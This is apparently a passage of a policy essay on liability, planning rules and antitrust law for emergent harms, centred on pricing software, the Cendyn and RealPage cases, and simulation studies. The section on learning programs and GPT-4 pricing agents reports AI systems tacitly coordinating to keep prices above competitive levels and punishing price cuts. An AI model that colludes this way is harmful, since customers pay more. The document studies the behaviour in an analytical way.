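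Now suppose the company owns only $30 million. A leak would cost it $30 million, and the town would bear the other $70 million. The alarm saves the company 3% of $30 million, or $0.9 million a year, so the company doesn't buy it. A richer company that could pay in full but expects to escape half of the lawsuits wouldn't buy it either, because the alarm would save it only $1.5 million a year.

With the same numbers, a negligence rule gives the company a stronger incentive to have the alarm. A company with the alarm has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so the alarm saves it everything it would otherwise expect to pay.

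| Company | Yearly saving from the alarm under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full and never escapes a lawsuit | $3 million | $5 million |
| Owns $30 million and never escapes a lawsuit | $0.9 million | $1.5 million |
| Can pay in full but escapes half of the lawsuits | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |

Under a negligence rule, the company that escapes half of the lawsuits would buy the $2 million alarm, but the one with $30 million in assets would not. A company would need about $67 million in assets for the alarm to be worth buying under strict liability, and $40 million under negligence. These figures assume that courts know what care was reasonable and never blame a careful company. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) disputes the common view that negligence generally works better than strict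 liability when defendants are poor or elusive.

A poor company won't choose to buy insurance, either, because full cover would cost about $5 million a year, while going without costs it $1.5 million a year on average. The government could make insurance compulsory, and an insurer that charged $5 million without the alarm and $2 million with it would give the company the right incentive. But the insurer would have to check that the alarm worked, much as a government inspector would.

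### Combining liability with other rules

Liability is also cheap to enforce because courts examine a firm's care only after an accident (Shavell 2012). If 1,000 stores all had the alarm, there would be about 20 leaks a year, so courts would hear about 20 cases, while a regulator who visited every store would make 1,000 inspections. Liability would lose this advantage if a trial cost more than 50 times as much as an inspection, and a regulator could save money by visiting only a sample of stores. But with fewer cases, courts can examine each one much more closely.

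A tax on risk is another outcome rule, and it reaches firms that would escape a lawsuit. But the government must estimate the expected harm to set the tax, whereas under liability it can wait and see what harm occurs. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011), the best combination uses liability in full and adds a tax only to make up for missing lawsuits. For the company that escapes half of its lawsuits, the tax would be $2.5 million a year without the alarm and $1 million with it. The alarm would then save the company $1.5 million in tax and $1.5 million in damages, so the company would buy one. To set that tax, however, officials would need to know the accident rates with and without the alarm and whether the company had one, and with that knowledge they could simply require the alarm.

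Requiring the alarm need not replace liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and some firms escape suit or cannot pay. Suppose a second safeguard, a thicker tank wall, costs $1 million a year and prevents $1.5 million of harm at some sites but almost none at others. The regulator can require the alarm everywhere, because it is worth having everywhere, and leave the walls unregulated. Companies that can pay for their leaks will build the thicker wall where it prevents more harm than it costs. The poor company won't build it, but it will still have the alarm.

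The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer add a reason to limit liability for firms that comply with such a standard, which is that courts make mistakes. If courts wrongly blamed a careful company for half of its leaks, that company would expect to pay $1 million a year. A company that expected to earn less than that would never open, even if its customers would have gained far more. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does, the government should set safety standards in advance and reduce, or sometimes remove, the penalties for firms that comply.

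### Yadav's argument about automated markets

In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), the law professor Yesha Yadav argues that liability fails in financial markets where software does most of the trading. High-speed trading programs buy and sell in millionths of a second, so nobody can approve each trade. Programmers must predict how the market and other programs will behave, and even careful programmers will sometimes be wrong. Yadav examines intent, negligence and strict liability, the three standards that securities law uses to hold traders responsible.

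Software can make intent easier to prove, because it leaves records of every order and investigators can read the code. A regulator fined the brokerage firm Trillium for placing false orders 46,000 times over several weeks to lure other traders into the market. But traders with ordinary aims also disrupt markets, and a rule against intentional deception doesn't cover most of that disruption. Many traders send out floods of orders to get a good place in the queue, and by some estimates they quickly cancel more than 90% of them. Citadel Securities sent the Nasdaq exchange 65,000 orders for shares in a casino company in under a minute and cancelled every one. Citadel said its floods of orders were errors, and regulators accepted the explanation.

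Negligence covers carelessness but not reasonable mistakes, and in these markets a reasonable mistake can do enormous damage. Prices on different exchanges move together within milliseconds, and many programs react to news the same way. High-speed traders can leave the market as soon as it looks dangerous, as many did during the crash of May 2010. A study that Yadav cites found 18,520 sudden spikes and crashes between 2006 and 2011, most of them too short for anyone to intervene. If courts demanded more care, Yadav expects that some traders would take bigger risks to recover the cost of their precautions.

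Strict liability would make traders pay for reasonable mistakes too. Yadav objects that they cannot plan for the cost. A toy maker that expects 5% of its toys to be faulty can estimate the damage and put money aside. A trading firm cannot tell how far an error will spread, and the loss may exceed everything it owns. If even a cautious program could bankrupt the firm, it might as well run a riskier one that earns more.

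This last argument shows that the main problem is the one Shavell identified, that losses can be too large for the firm to pay. An insurer can price the risk of errors without predicting each one, just as it can set a fire premium without knowing which house will burn down, as long as it knows how many usually do. Small crashes happen often enough to be counted this way, but the largest do not. A trader who cannot prevent errors can also trade less or use simpler programs, which Yadav accepts would reduce the chance of large-scale damage.

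Yadav's own remedies fit this reading. One is a design rule that would slow trading slightly. The other is an outcome rule that would make exchanges contribute when a trader cannot cover the losses from its software. Exchanges have more money than the trader, see everyone's orders and can halt trading. They currently have a reason to be lenient, because they earn fees from the firms they supervise.

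How well the argument applies to another field depends on which of Shavell's conditions fails there. Landlords own buildings and can usually pay damages, and rents rise over months, so a court has time to act. But tenants have difficulty showing that anyone did wrong, or what the rent would otherwise have been. The largest social media companies can also pay, but a user may be unable to prove which feature caused the harm. AI agents are more like Yadav's trading programs. They can act faster than their users can check, and a small business that uses one may have assets worth far less than the damage the agent could do.

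### Tracing the harm and dividing the bill

The company that developed the agent's model may be able to pay damages, but an injured person would first have to trace the harm to it. Suppose a pharmacy's AI agent sends 1,000 customers the wrong medicine. The fault could lie in the model, in software that another company built around it, in the pharmacy's instructions or in false information on a web page that the agent read. Without a record of what the agent read and did, the customers cannot show which of these was at fault, and the party responsible escapes liability.

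A design rule can help here. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events, which preserves evidence of how an error happened, though it doesn't prevent the error. The law could also avoid the search for the cause by making the pharmacy pay regardless and letting it recover the money from its suppliers. That would give the pharmacy a reason to choose suppliers carefully. But the pharmacy may be the party least able to pay, and a large supplier may refuse to accept the risk in its contract.

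Better records don't settle who is responsible when a loss has several causes. Yadav describes a faulty program at Goldman Sachs that bought about 800,000 options contracts in 17 minutes. Other traders kept trading with it, although the volume should have warned them that something was wrong. The exchanges agreed to unwind the trades. Yadav asks whether the other traders should share responsibility for such a loss, and finds no easy answer, since their programs were reacting automatically.

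Splitting liability can also remove the incentive to prevent the loss. Suppose two trading firms, both able to pay damages, run programs that can set each other off, with a 5% chance each year of a $100 million loss. If either firm adds a safety check that costs $2 million a year, the chance falls to 2%. The check reduces the expected loss by $3 million a year, so one of the firms should add it. But if a court splits every loss equally, the firm that adds the check saves only $1.5 million a year, which is less than the check costs, so neither firm adds it. If ten firms shared the loss, the firm that added the check would save only $0.3 million a year.

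The court could instead charge each firm the whole $100 million. One of the two would then have enough reason to add the check. But if ten firms were involved, they would together pay $1 billion for a $100 million loss, and some would go bankrupt. Negligence works only if the court can decide which firm should have acted, and each can reasonably argue that it was the other.

The premise that the firm knows its system best is also weaker when harm emerges from the interaction of several systems. Each trading firm knows its own program but not its rival's, while the exchange sees the orders of both. An online marketplace is in a similar position with its sellers' pricing programs, and so is a company whose platform hosts many AI agents. If such a party can act on what it sees, holding it liable makes more sense than dividing liability among the participants.

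### When to require firms to plan

A firm has little reason to study a danger it will never have to pay for. A process duty requires the firm to study it anyway. Coglianese and Lazer favour this approach where firms vary and harm is hard to measure, because the alternatives work badly there. A regulator can limit a harmful output only if it can measure that output cheaply, and specifying equipment makes sense only if firms are much alike and their technology changes slowly.

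Meat plants meet neither condition, because some meat has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive, and plants differ widely. The same is true of plants that handle dangerous chemicals, because serious accidents are too rare to measure and the sites differ widely. A 1992 federal rule covers more than 25,000 of them, including drug factories and wastewater works. American regulators had begun looking for new methods after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The 1992 rule requires a company to work out what could go wrong in each process, rank the processes by factors such as how many workers are at risk, write operating procedures and have an audit every three years.

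Social media and AI seem to be in the same position. Firms differ, their systems change quickly, and much of the harm is hard to measure. This helps explain why the EU makes the largest platforms assess their own risks, and why AI developers write safety frameworks, which are their own plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

A regulator also has to decide whether to require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. Coglianese and Lazer show how requiring only the second can discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its plant will find a change that saves it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator will force firms to make any useful change they find, and there is also a 10% chance that the study will find one that helps the public but costs the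 firm $2 million. The firm would now lose $100,000 on average by doing the study, even before paying for it, so it won't do the study.

Massachusetts took the opposite course with its law on toxic chemicals. Firms that use large amounts must write a plan for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify it, but the firm doesn't have to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of sites said they had completed at least some of the projects in their plans. The law relies on firms finding changes that also make economic sense for them. It does little about dangers that are expensive to remove, which are the ones people most want regulated.

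### What planning rules achieved, and how they became paperwork

Outcomes improved after each of the three American programmes began. The agriculture department found *Salmonella* in 10% to 60% fewer samples than before, depending on the kind of meat. Illnesses from seven major food bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, and firms in Massachusetts cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999.

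Coglianese and Lazer warn that these comparisons do not control for other causes. The chemical industry's figures start five years before the 1992 rule, so some of the improvement may have come before it. Toxic emissions in Massachusetts fell by 87%, more than the national average, but many other New England states without a comparable law also beat the average. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash concluded that such methods can help reduce pollution, but the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the main form of protection.

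Compliance was much worse than the outcomes. When the agriculture department reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had not fully analyzed their hazards. Three years after a similar rule for seafood took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated it.

Part of the problem was that inspectors had learned a different job. Meat inspectors were at the plants continuously and could see whether workers followed a plan, but they often lacked the training to judge whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing every plan could take up to five more years. Fish inspectors visited once a year and looked at one product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork.

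A firm that writes its own plan for managing risks gains nothing by listing a danger that is expensive to fix and that an inspector would never notice. Yet regulators rely on the firm's knowledge because it can reveal those hidden dangers. Private auditors could add expertise, but the firm usually chooses and pays them, which gives them a reason to be lenient. More detailed rules would leave less room for evasion, but they would also take away the freedom that made planning attractive.

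There are few enough large platforms and AI developers for regulators to read every firm's plan, an advantage food inspectors lacked. But regulators still need staff who can judge whether a well-written risk assessment is also thorough, and a firm can leave out a danger it has measured privately. Food regulators partly addressed both problems by also testing samples of meat against limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so a plant with excellent records could still fail. An appeals court rejected the *Salmonella* limits in 2001, partly because some of the bacteria were on the meat before it reached the plant. To test a recommender system or an AI model in this way, a regulator would first have to find something that can be counted the way bacteria can.

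## Can conduct law reach price rises that no one agreed on?

Regulators can easily measure prices, so pricing software is a good test of how well a law against wrongful acts deals with emergent harm. American and European bans on price fixing both require some contact or understanding between rivals. If software can raise prices without either, those bans will not cover part of the harm.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

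Like the Sherman Act, Article 101 of the EU's treaty bans agreements between firms. It also bans "concerted practices", in which rivals coordinate through some contact without settling terms. Neither law covers a firm that decides alone. In a 2017 submission on algorithms that Chen cites, the EU accepted that every producer may change its prices in light of what it expects its rivals to do.

Suppose a town has two cinemas, each charging $10, and one raises its price to $12. The other cinema's owner can see that if she stays at $10, her rival will soon return to $10 and neither will gain. If she also charges $12, both will earn more. She has spoken to nobody, and a court could hardly order her to ignore a publicly posted price.

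Conspirators rarely leave a written record, so American courts accept circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices alone are not enough to prove an agreement. Plaintiffs must also show "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs that rivals exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two factors prove little, because the cinema owner, who has no agreement with rivals, also profits from high prices and passes up a chance to undercut. Much then depends on signs of contact. When rivals deal with the same supplier, lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its contracts with each rival as the spokes. Plaintiffs must also show a rim, which is an agreement among the rivals themselves.

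Slight contact can be enough for a court to find collusion. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had joined in, unless they had publicly distanced themselves or taken similar steps. In that case, though, someone had chosen the cap and announced it, which doesn't happen when a program finds a high price by itself.

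### Two hotel cases and two rulings on rent software

The leading American cases concern one vendor, Cendyn, whose software recommends room prices to hotels. Each hotel sends in prices and occupancy figures and receives new recommended prices at least once a day. According to the plaintiffs, Cendyn advertised that its clients accepted 90% of its recommendations.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a case brought by Las Vegas Strip hotel guests. The hotels had started using Cendyn's pricing software at different times over about a decade. The guests had alleged that the hotels agreed with one another, but they dropped that claim on appeal and argued instead that the separate software licences had together pushed prices up. The court held that each licence was an ordinary sales contract that left the hotel free to set its own prices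 and use other software. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that gamblers like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but they still compete for guests.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a research firm doesn't recommend a price for every room every day. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling puts shared pricing software beyond antitrust scrutiny, even though experts agree that the software can raise prices. The court said its analysis might change if the vendor shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, and it did not decide whether a firm may give a third party binding control of its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, which sets no precedent.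 Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reported the refusal and dozens of similar lawsuits.

Three months later another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a case about the same vendor in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). Guests of Atlantic City casino hotels alleged that Cendyn's software used every hotel's private data to recommend prices to each of them, and that the hotels knew it. They said Cendyn discouraged hotels from overriding its prices by keeping score of how often each one did so. A Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The guests alleged that between 2017 and 2019 occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%.

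The trial judge had thrown the case out partly because the guests had not explained how the software combined the data. The Third Circuit replied that they could not be expected to explain secret software before seeing it. It also rejected the defence that hotels could override the recommendations, since rivals who agree on a price are fixing prices even if they sometimes charge something else. The court decided only that the case could go ahead, so the guests still have to prove their allegations.

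The two rulings are more consistent than their results suggest, because the Las Vegas guests alleged neither an agreement nor pooled data. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, nevertheless described the second ruling as lowering the bar for plaintiffs. Whether a case survives now depends heavily on whether data is pooled.

Rulings on Yardi, which sells rent-setting software, show how hard it is to prove an agreement. In October 2025 a California court ruled for the company in *Mach v. Yardi*. According to LexBlog, the court relied heavily on source code and concluded that the plaintiffs had not shown that Yardi used one landlord's confidential data to advise another. In a separate case in autumn 2026, a federal judge in Washington state largely refused to rule for Yardi and let renters seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software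 Suit*. The law in these cases still punishes an agreement, but much of the proof concerns the software's design, specifically the data it takes in.

The Third Circuit also drew a doubtful inference in the Atlantic City ruling. An empty room costs a casino hotel more than it costs an ordinary hotel, because guests also gamble. Yet the hotels kept prices up, and the court inferred that each must have known the others would not undercut it, since "we can think of no other explanation". Economists have found other explanations, in which programs raise prices without any agreement between the firms.

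### How learning programs kept prices high

The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, published in 2020 by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. They simulated a market in which two firms, each using a program to set its price, chose prices at the same time in repeated rounds. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate with each other.

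Both used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each possible pair of prices from the last round and a column for each price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price after that pair. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate in the current row, but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time passes.

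After each round, the program corrects one entry. In the earlier example of the two online pharmacies, one entry might be $20,000. The program tries the price for that entry and earns $1,080. The best entry in the row it lands in is $21,000, and the program counts a dollar in the next round as 95 cents today. The new evidence is therefore $1,080 plus 95% of $21,000, or $21,030. If the program moves the entry 15% of the way towards the new evidence, the entry rises to about $20,155.

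To measure the results, Calvano and colleagues used an index of how much of the possible gain from collusion the firms captured:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what firms earn when each does the best it can in a single round, given the other's price. In the pharmacy example, each would charge $13.50 and earn $722.50 a day. A single owner of both would charge $30.50 and earn $1,300.50 a day at each. If both charged $20, each would earn $1,080 a day, and the index would be 62%. In the simulations, the index was mostly between 70% and 90% with two firms. In the main setup, it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

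High prices can last if cutting them doesn't pay. Suppose the pharmacies both charge $20 and change prices daily. One that cuts its price to $16.10 earns about $1,232 that day, a gain of $152. If its rival then drops to $13.50, the first can do no better than match it and earn $722.50 a day, which is $357.50 less than when both charged $20. One day of this punishment wipes out the gain. If the rival took a week to notice the cut, the gain would reach about $1,065, and the punishment would have to last three days to wipe it out. Software that checks prices constantly therefore makes collusion easier to sustain.

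Calvano and colleagues tested directly for punishment by forcing one trained program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both then climbed back to roughly their old prices within several rounds, though nobody had programmed them to do this.

### What later experiments changed

Those programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulation matched the real one. Chen found little evidence that sellers use complex learning programs of this kind, since most commercial tools follow fixed instructions.

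A more serious criticism is that high prices may reflect bad learning. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023). Suppose a pharmacy's program tries $16 on the one day that its rival is trying $13. It earns little, lowers its estimate of what $16 earns and may never try that price again, although it would have been profitable on most other days. If both programs explore too little, both can get stuck at high prices without either punishing the other. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes similarly found that prices depend on how the programs are designed to learn. Programs that learned only from the price they had charged set prices well above the competitive level, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned came much closer to it.

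Poor exploration cannot explain all the high prices, because Calvano and colleagues observed programs punishing price cuts. But the difference between punishing and being stuck at a high price matters for the law. Sethi would prove collusion by making a simulated rival cut its price and checking whether the program retaliates. A program that is merely stuck would pass this test, although its customers pay just as much.

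Large language models, which generate text and can follow written instructions, do not need 850,000 rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2025), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received its past prices, sales and profits, its rival's prices, and its own earlier notes. Each copy was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

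In the experiment, one version of the instructions told the model not to undermine profitability, and the other reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but they were higher under the first, where profits came close to the monopoly level. The models' notes under the first version also showed more concern about starting a price war. A lawyer would find an ordinary business goal in either version, yet the small difference in wording changed what customers paid.

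Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a similar pattern in simulated share trading, where the programs had private information about what a share was worth. Traders who compete hard on such information push the price towards the true value, which erodes their own profit. The learning programs traded more cautiously and kept more profit. In some markets they did so through punishment, trading aggressively after a price movement that suggested a rival had stopped holding back. In others they had abandoned aggressive trading after a few unlucky results, which is the exploration problem again. Chen notes a paradox in these findings, since informative prices help the programs collude and the collusion then makes prices less informative.

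### Evidence from real markets

Real sellers don't publish their code, so researchers have to infer what software does from prices. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available around 2017, but nobody outside the firms knew which stations had adopted it, so the researchers looked for stations that abruptly began changing prices more times a day and reacting faster to rivals.

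Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for example because their managers expect demand to grow. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues used the share of each brand's other stations that had adopted, since head offices often drive the decision. Sethi's example of markets with two stations, where margins rose only once both had adopted, comes from this study. The increase took about a year to appear, which suggests that the programs were learning. Margins did not rise at stations without a nearby competitor. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped those stations too, so the pattern points to weaker competition.

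But the study cannot show whether neighbouring stations bought their software from the same vendor. If they did, the price rise might have come through that vendor, whose role a court could examine. If they used different programs that learned to avoid price wars, a rule against agreements would not apply, because there would be no agreement.

The mechanism is easier to see among Amazon sellers, because their pricing tools are simple. In Leon Musolff's data on more than 100,000 products, many sellers used rules such as matching the lowest competing price, which can set off a price war between programs. Some sellers escaped by resetting their prices much higher, often at night. Rivals' programs, set to stay just below the lowest competitor, raised their prices too, and the undercutting began again. One seller can exploit another's program this way without sending it anything except a public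 price. Shoppers gain during the price wars and lose after the resets, so the software's effect on average prices depends on how often sellers reset.

Not all the evidence points to harm. Chen reports that Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting found little or no sign of collusive pricing on Bol.com, a Dutch marketplace. Where a product had only one seller, prices were lower when software set them than when people did. Another study Chen cites, of physical shops that adjusted prices to their stock, found savings without overall harm to customers.

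Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found both effects in American rental housing. They used records of which property managers had bought pricing software to compare rents between 2005 and 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times, as efficient pricing would. But their market model fitted the data better if landlords using the same software were maximising joint profits, and they used it to estimate the extra cost at about $25 a month per flat. Like the German estimate, that figure cannot show whether the landlords had agreed to anything.

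### Where an agreement rule stops

A rule that requires an agreement can reach rivals who knowingly give one vendor their private data and follow its prices, and the remedy can be large. A court approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters in the RealPage litigation (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The rule is weaker where competitors use one vendor that keeps their data separate. In western states, *Gibson* protects that arrangement unless there is evidence of an agreement among the rivals, so vendors have a reason to separate the data even if their recommendations still push competitors' prices up together.

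The rule does not cover separate programs that learn to punish price cuts, programs that get stuck at high prices, or sellers who use public prices to lead rivals' software to raise its own. There is strong evidence that these things can happen, but little evidence of how much they cost shoppers. The best field study, from Germany, cannot separate their effects from those of a shared vendor.

Lawmakers could write a conduct rule that does not require an agreement. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a measure called regret and connects it to regulating collusion. Regret is the extra profit per round that a seller would have made by always charging the best single price, given what its rivals actually charged. When both pharmacies charge $20, each could have earned about $152 a day more by charging $16.10. A large and lasting regret suggests that a seller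 is holding back from competition. It would show up whether the program was punishing rivals or had explored too little, and an auditor who could estimate demand could measure it without knowing what anyone intended.

However, the measure fails in the case of the fast and slow pharmacies. The fast one's speed is the reason both prices are high, but it has no regret because it always charges its most profitable price. The slow one charges $15.50 while the fast one charges $14.30. If the fast one's price had stayed at $14.30, the slow one would have earned about $28 a day more by charging $13.82. The audit would therefore flag the slow pharmacy and clear the fast one.

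## What design rules do to pricing software

The federal lawsuit against RealPage began as a conduct case and ended mostly with rules about software design. The Justice Department accused the company and six large landlords of illegally agreeing to share private data and align rents. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as a binding order. The department filed the terms on 24 November 2025 and explains them in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025).

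RealPage licenses three programs that recommend rents. Two of them, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew on confidential records from competing buildings, such as signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The third, Lease Rent Options, used the data a landlord entered, which sometimes included a rival's private information.

### Training the software and running it

The decree has separate rules for training a model and running it. Training finds general patterns in past data, such as how much less likely tenants are to renew after a 5% rent increase. Running the software, which the decree calls "runtime operation", applies those patterns to a particular building today. For a building with 200 flats, 12 of them empty, the model predicts how many people will apply for a flat, and the software combines this with the vacancies and expiring leases to recommend a rent. If the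 software also reads the leases that the building across the street signed yesterday, its recommendation will reflect a rival's unadvertised discounts.

At runtime, RealPage's software may now use only public data and the landlord's own private data. For training, RealPage may also use other landlords' private records if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It may not train on private rent figures, except in one model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

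The decree also limits how local the patterns can be. RealPage's three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and new models may not use private data to distinguish between any areas within the country. The Justice Department reasoned that a state is usually larger than a housing market, so statewide patterns reveal little about rents in one city.

A new building has no records of its own, so the decree makes an exception. If its owner has no comparable building, the software may use records from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. The software may not use the same records for competing buildings in the same area.

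Other terms deal with features that pushed rents up. According to the complaint, the software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' rents. It never recommended less than the floor, but it could recommend more than the ceiling. Suppose the floor for a flat was $1,800 and the ceiling $2,200. If the model calculated $1,700 in a bad month, the software recommended $1,800. If it calculated $2,400 in a good month, the software could recommend $2,400. Under the decree, rivals' private data cannot determine either limit, and the software must be able to go below the floor by the same percentage as it can go above the ceiling. If the landlord chooses 5%, the software could recommend $1,710 in the bad month and $2,310 in the good one.

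| How the software or company could raise rents | Term of the decree |
|---|---|
| The software reads rivals' current leases | It may use only the landlord's own private data and public data at runtime |
| Models learn from rivals' recent local leases | Training data must be old and cannot show patterns within a state |
| Recommendations can pass the ceiling but not the floor | The limits must be symmetrical |
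| The software accepts its own recommendations, or RealPage presses landlords to accept them | Each landlord controls automatic acceptance, and RealPage may not require or reward it |
| The software aims to let fewer flats, which pushes up the recommended rent | RealPage may not artificially lower the target |
| Landlords discuss pricing at RealPage's meetings | RealPage may not host talks about pricing strategy, or about market trends based on private data |

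Most of these are design rules, but the bans on rewarding acceptance and hosting discussions are conduct rules. The decree also requires a compliance policy, staff training and yearly certification. A monitor will check compliance for three years at RealPage's expense, and the department can extend the term by up to 18 months. It can also inspect the source code. The decree lasts seven years, though the department may end it after four. During the first five years, the department can ask the court for additional terms if it decides that the existing ones have not solved the problem. This option partly answers the objection that a regulator must know in advance which features matter.

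### Ways that rents could stay high

The decree stops rivals from sharing current private data through RealPage, but software can raise rents in other ways. In an example the American Antitrust Institute (2026) gave the Justice Department, RealPage recommends a 20% increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord expects the others to receive similar advice, and can safely raise rents by 10%. This requires no private data, and giving landlords more freedom to reject recommendations wouldn't prevent it, since they all reject the 20% increase.

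RealPage may also train on recent local figures that anyone can get, such as Zillow's monthly rent data, and combine them with its older private records. A landlord can also enter what he has learned about his competitors. The Justice Department says RealPage may not pass this information to other landlords, but the institute reads the decree as letting the software use it to advise the landlord who entered it. In a city with few large landlords, one of them might know most of his competitors' plans.

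The institute also found that RealPage could read one definition as protecting only landlords who don't use its software, which would let the software use every customer's data at runtime. The department's explanation contradicts that reading, and RealPage agreed that a court could interpret the terms in light of their competitive purpose.

The decree binds only RealPage, so landlords could switch to another vendor or write their own programs. In the simulations described earlier, separate learning programs kept prices high without sharing anything.

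The data limits may also make the software worse. A model without recent local lease data will be slower to detect that demand in one city has fallen and to recommend a rent cut. The institute wondered why RealPage accepted these limits and suggested that the company may know a way around them.

In July 2026 the department proposed stricter terms for Willow Bridge, one of the landlords it had sued, which manages more than 240,000 flats. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the terms would bar Willow Bridge from using an outside program trained on other landlords' data, however old. They would also bar it from pooling data from the different owners whose buildings it manages, and from agreeing with a competitor to use the same program. A program that complied with the RealPage decree could therefore violate these terms. The proposed judgment is more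 lenient about public data, and the Justice Department (2026) specifies that information does not become nonpublic merely because people have to buy a subscription to see it.

### How the court, the critics and RealPage responded

The government received eight public comments on the RealPage decree. The Justice Department stood by the terms in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 8 May, and told the court that they fully resolved the problem (Perlman 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement later that month (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The approval did not end the states' lawsuits. A group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal leaves them with nothing to sue over (Law360, *States Say DOJ's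 RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

RealPage and its critics both suggest that the decree will change little. The company said the terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned, according to Common Dreams. It had let customers remove nonpublic data from the software the year before. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, a law firm's advice to landlords, called the case "much ado about nothing". Tara Pincock of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, complained in *Can We Please Stop Letting Price-Fixers Off the Hook* (2026) that companies caught fixing prices face few federal consequences. RealPage's lawyer maintains that its use of data reduced rents and vacancies, according to ProPublica.

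### What the software did to rents

RealPage's claim is partly right, since landlords with pricing software cut rents more in bad times. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, also found that these landlords' buildings were fuller than similar ones during the recession of 2008 to 2010 and emptier during the recovery of 2014 to 2016.

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. If the software only helped landlords follow demand, rents and occupancy among its users should move in the same direction as more buildings adopted it. Instead, where more neighbours had the same program, users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Rising costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also tested a model of the market. The test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same program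 but found no significant sign of it between users of different programs.

The test also favoured joint profit maximisation among users of Lease Rent Options before RealPage bought that program in 2017. Lease Rent Options had no pooled database of private leases and relied on what each landlord typed in. Some landlords may have typed in rivals' confidential information, but the result is also what one would expect if a shared set of pricing rules could raise rents by itself. This matters for the decree, which restricts shared pricing rules much less than shared data.

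The size of the effect is still uncertain. The paper estimates it at $25 a month per flat for 4.2 million flats. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), dated six days later, give $53 and include a warning that the results are not forensic evidence of collusion. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), which built on an earlier version of their work, gives $70. The lowest estimate comes to about $1.3 billion a year. The renters' settlement fund of nearly $360 million covers about seven years of leases. If the harm was $1.3 billion in each of those years, the fund would repay roughly 4% of it.

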